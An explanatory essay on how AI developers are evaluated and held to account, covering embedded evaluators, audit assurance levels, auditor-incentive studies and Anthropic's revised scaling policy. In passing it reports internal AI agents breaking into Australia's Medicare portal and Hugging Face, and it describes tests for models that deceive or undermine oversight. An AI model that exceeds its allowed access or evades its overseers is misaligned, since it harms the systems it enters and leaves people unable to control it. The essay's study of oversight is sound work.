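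Eswatini, a southern African country of just over a million people, has begun to try this. On 27 October 2026, its standards authority and the organisation AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard reports that one aim is to reduce dependence on external assessments. The partners will train auditors, regulators and standards officers, and have proposed a laboratory to test AI systems against African languages, data and infrastructure. These tests could find failures that a foreign evaluator would miss, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests in English but not in siSwati.

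So far the centre has little testing capacity. allAfrica reports that the centre will start by reforming the standards authority's internal operations, and that any certification service will depend on validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation. The centre also plans to draw on two ISO/IEC standards on managing AI and its risks. Eswatini would therefore stop relying on foreign testers but keep using standards that a private international committee wrote.

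Even a working laboratory would give Eswatini limited leverage. It could test a public model through the same interface as any customer, and the government could decline to buy one that failed. But it could not examine a developer's internal agents, like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal, without the developer's consent. If Eswatini insisted, a large company could withdraw from the country at almost no cost, and local users would lose the product. Neighbouring governments would have more bargaining power if they accepted each other's test results and acted together. The partners plan a summit in July 2027 to advance such cooperation.

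### People with nothing to withdraw

Most people have no subscription to cancel. In the card study, only 2.9 per cent of American consumers paid for one of the four companies' services in April 2026, and Bank of America Institute found a similar share among the bank's own customers. Free users can leave, but the companies lose little revenue when they do. Someone whose hospital or benefits office relies on a model usually can't opt out of it, because the institution is the customer.

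People who have never used the product, don't work for the company and own no part of it have nothing to exit from. Their government may have an exit option if it controls a large market or can test models. Governments of small or poor states often have no such option, and an undemocratic government may have the power to act but not want to use it for its people's benefit.

Even those who can exit would still face the gravest risks. A customer who closes her account can still catch an engineered disease, and a country that bans a model can still have an outbreak.

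## Independent evaluation of AI developers

People can object to a developer's conduct, or switch to another company, only if they know what the developer is doing. Much of that information stays inside the company, so the affected public depends on outsiders who have access to inspect it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups have tested early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. They examined, among other things, whether GPT-5 could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems.

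An evaluation is independent if the company being assessed does not control the evaluator's selection, pay, access or freedom to publish. A tester from outside the company does not necessarily meet these conditions.

### Five questions about an evaluator

Suppose that the developer in the pathogen example asks a small biosecurity firm to test its model before release.

A developer that selects its own evaluator can pick a firm known for lenient reports and drop one whose last report it found too harsh.

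An evaluator that hopes the developer will hire it again next year has a reason to describe a worrying result mildly. Field experiments in other industries suggest that how auditors are paid affects what they report.

An evaluator's findings depend on its access. If it can use only the public chatbot, whose filters block dangerous questions, it could learn how well the filters resist its own attempts to bypass them, but not how much the model would help an attacker who got past them.

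An evaluation firm might find a serious problem, but its contract might let the developer delete the finding from the public report or withhold it until after the model's release.

*Who must act on the findings?* An evaluator can be free of the developer's control in every other respect and still publish a damning report that changes nothing. This question is more about whether the evaluator's work leads to accountability than about its independence.

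### What a thorough audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives the most detailed account of how outsiders could scrutinize a leading developer. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors verify the developer's claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

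Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of AI developers had the same access as ordinary users, and that developers' reports often omitted the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, although companies changed their systems frequently.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate test of one model can still give a misleading picture of the developer. A company may run dozens of versions of a model, some with broader permissions than the public product. It may change a filter the week after the test. Its public service may be secure while its model weights are easy to steal. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI system, so even a flawless test of the public ChatGPT would have missed it.

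The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below, plus more.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
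| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models and training data, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
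| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In the pathogen example, an AAL-1 auditor would run its own tests for a few weeks, read what the company supplied, and otherwise take the company largely at its word. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, confirm that customers were getting the same model, and ask staff how they had actually decided to release it. An AAL-3 auditor would watch the release decision as it happened. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company is cheating, and the authors think it may eventually be needed to verify safety agreements between the United States and China.

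They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027, but only with heavy investment.

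The safeguards for independence also get stricter at each level. An AAL-1 auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, staff must wait before moving between auditor and developer, and the auditor can't depend too heavily on one client. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. The developer may therefore still pay at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels that the authors considered achievable soon, and audits at these levels cannot rule out deliberate deception.

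The proposal is also limited to developers that keep their model weights private, and it leaves out slow social harms, such as people losing skills as they come to rely on AI. The authors describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or UL Solutions, which assess AI systems or other products and could gain work if audits became normal. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, but it is a reason for people who don't stand to benefit to test the case for private auditors.

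### Following the rules and having good ones

Brundage and colleagues say auditors can judge a company against its own policies, the applicable regulations, and the industry's best practices. Private rule-makers write the company policies and much of the best practice. One of the paper's sample conclusions for AAL-2 is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". The developer in the pathogen example would pass that audit because it followed the rule, even though the rule was lax. A higher assurance level would only make the auditors more certain that the developer had followed it.

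Evaluators can partly judge whether a rule is good enough. They can work out whether a test would detect the dangerous ability, whether the filters would stop a determined attacker, and roughly how much risk remains if everything works as planned. But a biosecurity firm has no better claim than the developer to decide how much risk of an epidemic other people should have to bear. The firm could usefully report separately on whether the company kept to its threshold and on how much danger the threshold leaves. A regulator or parliament could then decide whether that danger is acceptable.

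### How current evaluators compare

The table applies the five questions to the main kinds of evaluator now at work. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US government's testing centre. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology and publishes the AI Safety Index, a scorecard of AI companies.

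| Evaluator | Who selects it? | Who pays? | What may it see? | Who decides what the public can read? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester that the developer commissions | The developer | Often the developer | What the contract allows, which may be little more than a customer sees | Largely the developer | Nobody outside the company |
| METR | The developer, by inviting it | Mainly donors | At Anthropic, roughly what the company's own risk teams see | METR, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Nobody |
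| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | The institute, within its agreements with developers | Nobody |
| CAISSI | The US government | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | In practice, the White House | Nobody |
| Future of Life Institute | Itself | Donors | Public information, and companies' answers to a survey | The institute | Nobody |

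None of these evaluators can make a developer delay or change a model, but developers sometimes act on their findings. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The British institute has done such work since at least 2024, when it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. This influence depends on the developer's willingness to give testers access and listen to them.

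The scorecard has the opposite strengths and weaknesses from a commissioned test. Companies can't choose the Future of Life Institute, pay it or edit its conclusions, but they control much of its evidence. Outside experts grade the companies on material the institute collects. The highest grade in the July 2025 edition was Anthropic's C+. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI answered a question about outside testing by naming the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant". A grader can tell from this answer that testing took place, but not what OpenAI considered irrelevant. A developer might also question the neutrality of a scorecard from a group that campaigns for stricter rules.

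### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, documented the incident. The two groups needed OpenAI's cooperation because it held the records of what its agents had done. They published their findings under their own names on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

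The public therefore got more than OpenAI's account. But OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry and also controlled access to the main evidence. Publication on the same day suggests some coordination, though it doesn't show that OpenAI could change the outside reports. METR later began investigating similar incidents at Anthropic.

Evaluators had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures may occur while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and habits as much as on the model. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to work inside the company with an employee's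 access. It had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become such an evaluator, but its point about timing also fits the Medicare breach.

### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised "embedded" outside evaluators, who would work inside each company with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a commitment to independent external auditors.

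The first evaluator Anthropic named was a poor choice. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, and would pay it directly for the work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. Accenture fails that test because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic.

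In October Reuters reported that both companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of the seven principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published on 22 September is time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the finding is that a model is unsafe to release, the public might not hear of it until after the release.

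### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic then made a concession, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to the Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

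METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier learn more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It knows more about the pathogen threshold than the other outside evaluators do, but for now it has the least freedom to publish what it finds. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom.

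UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but METR lacks the inspectors' legal backing. A bank cannot choose or remove its inspectors, and their agency can issue orders, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there.

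### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Their assignments are fairly narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

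Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has described its terms in the most detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* answers most of the five questions:

- *Selection:* OpenAI agreed to the pilot and must approve each member of the team.
- *Pay:* Transluce takes no money for the work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- *Access:* For six weeks from early December, staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and the intermediate reasoning that the models write out. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
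- *Publication:* Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.
- *Action:* A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report, but nothing in the published terms obliges it to act.

The ban on publishing results about models used only inside OpenAI is the most damaging of these terms. The public would learn nothing about these models from the report, even though an internal agent caused the Medicare breach. The board committee, which has authority over the company, will see the results, but it is part of the same organisation.

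Conversations with staff are also restricted. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. The assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. These conditions could well keep an employee with a serious concern from speaking up. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact material merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly how the restrictions affected its conclusions.

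This access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots as valuable work by credible groups but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge. He also says Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

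Both companies' arrangements are better than what came before. Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI hasn't yet kept its promise with any. Neither arrangement requires anyone to act on the evaluators' findings, but a published report could still help someone with legal power over the company. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement over 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

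### When the government's tester goes quiet

A government evaluator does not depend on developers for its income, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has been given a task that could compromise its impartiality. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A bad test result for an American model would give foreign regulators a reason to act.

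In 2026 White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* adds that they had it take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre kept testing models for the government. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving the centre's role, so in this case the pressure to stop publishing did not come from the developers.

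Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had still not resumed publishing and had no permanent leader. The White House had forced out one director within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

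The money would help the centre. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The cost estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing* imply that this entire budget would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits a year.

Some secrecy is reasonable, but a tester can withhold dangerous details and still publish its overall conclusion. Under a halt on all reports, outsiders cannot tell whether a model did badly or whether the centre tested it at all. An evaluator therefore needs some protection from the government that funds it, as well as from AI developers.

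### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine AI developers and that a new non-profit standards board oversee the auditors. They model the board on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The AI board would set rules for how auditors work, subject to final approval by the government, and could withdraw the accreditation of an auditor that did a bad job.

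Such a board could change the answers to several of the five questions. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. The board could require auditors to disclose their financial ties and help settle disputes over access. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would have to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors already do. The AI Evaluator Forum has taken a smaller step in this direction by publishing a standard for the minimum conditions of an evaluation, which Transluce will use to report on its time at OpenAI.

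The division of labour might also have limited the damage in CAISSI's case, because a government that approves general rules for auditors has less opportunity to suppress a particular report than one that employs the testers. It could still weaken the rules or leave the board without members, and the developers would probably lobby it to do so.

A board that oversaw auditors could make sure they were competent and honest, but it would need separate authority over developers' own frameworks to rule that one allowed too much risk.

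## What keeps auditors truthful in other industries

AI developers choose their own evaluators and often pay them, as companies in many other industries do with their auditors. Researchers have measured how this arrangement affects reports about factory pollution, working conditions and corporate bonds.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

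The rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking the measurements properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

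The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
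- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors had also reported 73 per cent of the plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Honest errors would have scattered the readings on both sides of the limit, so auditors were probably inventing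 numbers that would not attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

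Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, so a plant could have run its filters for the auditor's visit and switched them off afterwards. That would make an honest auditor look dishonest. But plants under both systems could do this, and those with stricter auditors had more reason to, so it does not explain why false reports became rarer under the new system.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimate also depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants in the old system, and capping the top 1 per cent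 of readings roughly halves it.

Only the dirtiest plants cut pollution in response to honest audits, probably because they had good reason to fear the regulator's penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases. It made such threats in less than 10 per cent of cases when the reading was under one and a half times the limit.

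### Why the parts cannot be separated

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. With only 473 plants, they had too few to test every change separately. The changes also support one another:

| Change made on its own | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | If the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, the auditor still has a reason to skip it |
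| Flat pay from a central pool | If plants choose the auditor, they can still pick a lenient one |
| Repeat measurements | A reputation for leniency still wins an auditor more work from plants |
| Higher pay | If nobody checks, an auditor can keep the extra money and invent the readings |

The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. Pollution readings in the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while readings in the old system did not jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but it is weaker evidence than the random comparison because something else could have changed for those plants at the start of the year.

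The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that a central fund is enough, because a fund that still let companies choose their auditors would leave out a part of the package that may have been essential. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

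The design depends on a quantity that two people can measure in the same way. An auditor and an engineering college can sample the same chimney with the same technology and compare both results with a legal limit. Two biosecurity firms testing how much an AI model helps someone grow a pathogen may ask different questions and disagree in good faith. Paying them to match each other's results would reward them for agreeing, even if both got inaccurate results from the same bad test.

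### Nearly 17,000 factory audits

Clothing and toy brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers follow codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

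Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The number varied with who paid and who did the audit:

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
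| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | About 5% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | About 2% more |
| The longest-serving auditor had more years at the company | More, but by less with each extra year |

Graduate degrees made no detectable difference.

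Most of these results have plausible explanations. A factory that pays for an audit may hire a different auditor if the report is harsh. An auditor who returns may have become friendly with the managers, or may keep looking for the same problems as last time. Training courses teach auditors how to detect false payroll records. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women, who talked more openly to other women. But the researchers could not observe which of these mechanisms caused the results.

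Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, can't explain the results. They also allowed for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix problems over time. But nobody assigned payers or auditors at random, so the results are correlations. If buyers tended to make a factory pay once its conditions improved, for example, audits paid for by factories would find fewer violations even if every auditor was honest. The researchers' interviews gave no sign that buyers did this, and the auditing company mainly chose teams by language and availability. Even so, the researchers could not rule out other hidden causes and called for randomised experiments.

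The study also counts only the violations that auditors recorded. No second team checked the factories, so the true number is unknown. A team that records more violations may be more careful, or it may be fussier about trivial faults.

The researchers also left out some kinds of violation because auditors applied the relevant rules only to certain factories or interpreted them differently from country to country. These included violations of the right to organise, which the Fair Labor Association's auditors also seldom reported. The results are therefore more informative about rules that are fairly easy to apply, such as a ban on locked fire exits, than about matters of judgement, such as whether an AI model's remaining risk is acceptable.

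The 8 per cent difference associated with payment is much smaller than the 80 per cent fall in false reports in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things and are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with the view that changing who pays auditors is only part of what keeps them truthful.

Short and colleagues recommend that auditing companies regularly rotate their staff, since returning auditors record fewer violations. Rotation has a drawback where an auditor needs a long time to understand the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for longer than a year may be better in complex settings such as financial auditing.

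### When Standard and Poor's changed who paid

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. From 1970 Moody's, one of the two main American rating agencies, charged companies for rating the bonds they issued. The other, Standard and Poor's (S&P), charged the investors who used its ratings. In July 1974 S&P began charging the issuers too.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout, while S&P charged investors until 1974 and issuers after that. Before S&P switched, Moody's ratings were higher on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until there was no longer a difference.

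Comparing S&P with Moody's isolates the effect of payment. If S&P's ratings had risen because companies had become safer, Moody's ratings of the same bonds should have risen too, and the gap would have remained. But the gap closed, and Moody's had not changed its fees, which suggests that something changed at S&P.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater potential conflict of interest. In the published version of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) measure this potential by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This makes it less likely that the ratings rose because S&P happened to adopt a new method in the same year, since a general change in method would probably have raised other ratings too.

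The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which Jiang and colleagues translate into a saving of $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

The study shows that ratings rose when issuers started to pay, but higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that companies share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. It finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with agencies paid by investors. If so, payment by issuers created a conflict of interest but also gave agencies information that improved their ratings.

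Closer ties don't always make ratings more accurate, though. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for firms with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or pressure the agency. The study concerns the length of the relationship, not who pays, so it doesn't refute the argument about access, but it suggests that an agency can know a client better and still rate it too generously.

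Researchers can settle at least some of this argument because they can check which of thousands of bonds defaulted. AI evaluators have no comparable record for catastrophic risks. An evaluator who badly underestimated the chance of an engineered epidemic could appear to be right for many years.

Rating agencies also face a conflict of interest when investors pay for the ratings, because an investor who already owns a bond may want it to have a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings can lean towards what those investors prefer, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias.

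### Reputation as a substitute

Defenders of the usual arrangement, in which companies pay their own auditors, argue that reputation keeps auditors honest. People listen to a rating agency only if they trust it, so no single fee should be worth the loss of that trust. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out this argument but notes that several studies have found that ratings are higher when issuers pay for them.

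The argument is strongest when auditors are few and well known and their mistakes become public. Duflo and colleagues accept that such markets give auditors better incentives, even when the audited companies hire them. But they add that recent American experience suggests even a very concentrated market does not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. A handful of agencies dominated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave high grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so some of the agency's own staff had better estimates than the ratings it sold.

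Auditors' truthfulness also depends on whose opinion they rely on for work. Before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The auditors stayed in business anyway because the plants chose them, and a reputation for leniency could bring in more work than one for accuracy.

Some auditors in Gujarat did do good work. A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that the better auditors seemed to earn more, though the estimates were imprecise, and that their clients received fewer costly penalties. It suggests that these auditors survived by using their good name to protect selected clients from the regulator, though those clients may simply have polluted less. If the suggestion is right, the auditors were partly selling their reputation, and the regulator could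 not safely treat it as a guarantee of honest audits.

Only some of the readers who learn to distrust an auditor can protect themselves. Mählmann found that investors paid less for the bonds of firms with long relationships with their rating agency, and that the link between ratings and interest rates weakened as the relationship lengthened. The investors had apparently noticed the problem and protected themselves by paying less, which people who might catch an engineered disease can't do.

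## Trusts, boards and review panels that can overrule a private body

An auditor can report that a model has crossed a developer's threshold, but only someone with authority over the company can stop the release. At most companies, that authority belongs to the executives and directors who approved the threshold, and they can also change it. A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model can therefore usually drop the promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

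A company's commitment binds it only if someone else can enforce it, even when the company objects. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a body within their corporate structure some power to do this. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and Meta both answer to panels outside their management.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Its central pledge, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises it, was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The pledge applied whatever other developers did, and it remained through several revisions.

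Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped it on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment only in certain situations involving "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

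| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety | Yes, until it does |
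| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic has no duty to delay if several developers are close together and some are careless. Yet it gives roughly this situation as its reason for the rewrite, and considers it likely enough to prepare for.

In the pathogen example, the effect depends on the attacker. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want to make a biological weapon. For expert teams that might make something far worse than COVID-19, it plans to extend those protections to more uses of its models. For the industry, it recommends going further, so that developers can argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past the filters or steal the model. So Anthropic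 has published what it thinks safety requires and said that it can't commit to providing it alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial gave unclear results. The second reason was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest protections alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged the strictest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

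Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily. It says it rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's intent, and the rewrite is at least more candid.

The argument about competitors is also partly right, since an attacker could use a careless developer's model instead. But every developer can make the same argument. If three companies each promise to delay only when the other two are careful, all three can keep their promises without any of them delaying. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead and whether its rivals' safeguards are good enough, often with little information about them.

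Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), expected people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from binding commitments. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had also included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that the promise never bound the company very tightly.

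Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders described below, before approving the changes, but it does not need the trust's agreement. Regulators, outside evaluators and the public also have no vote.

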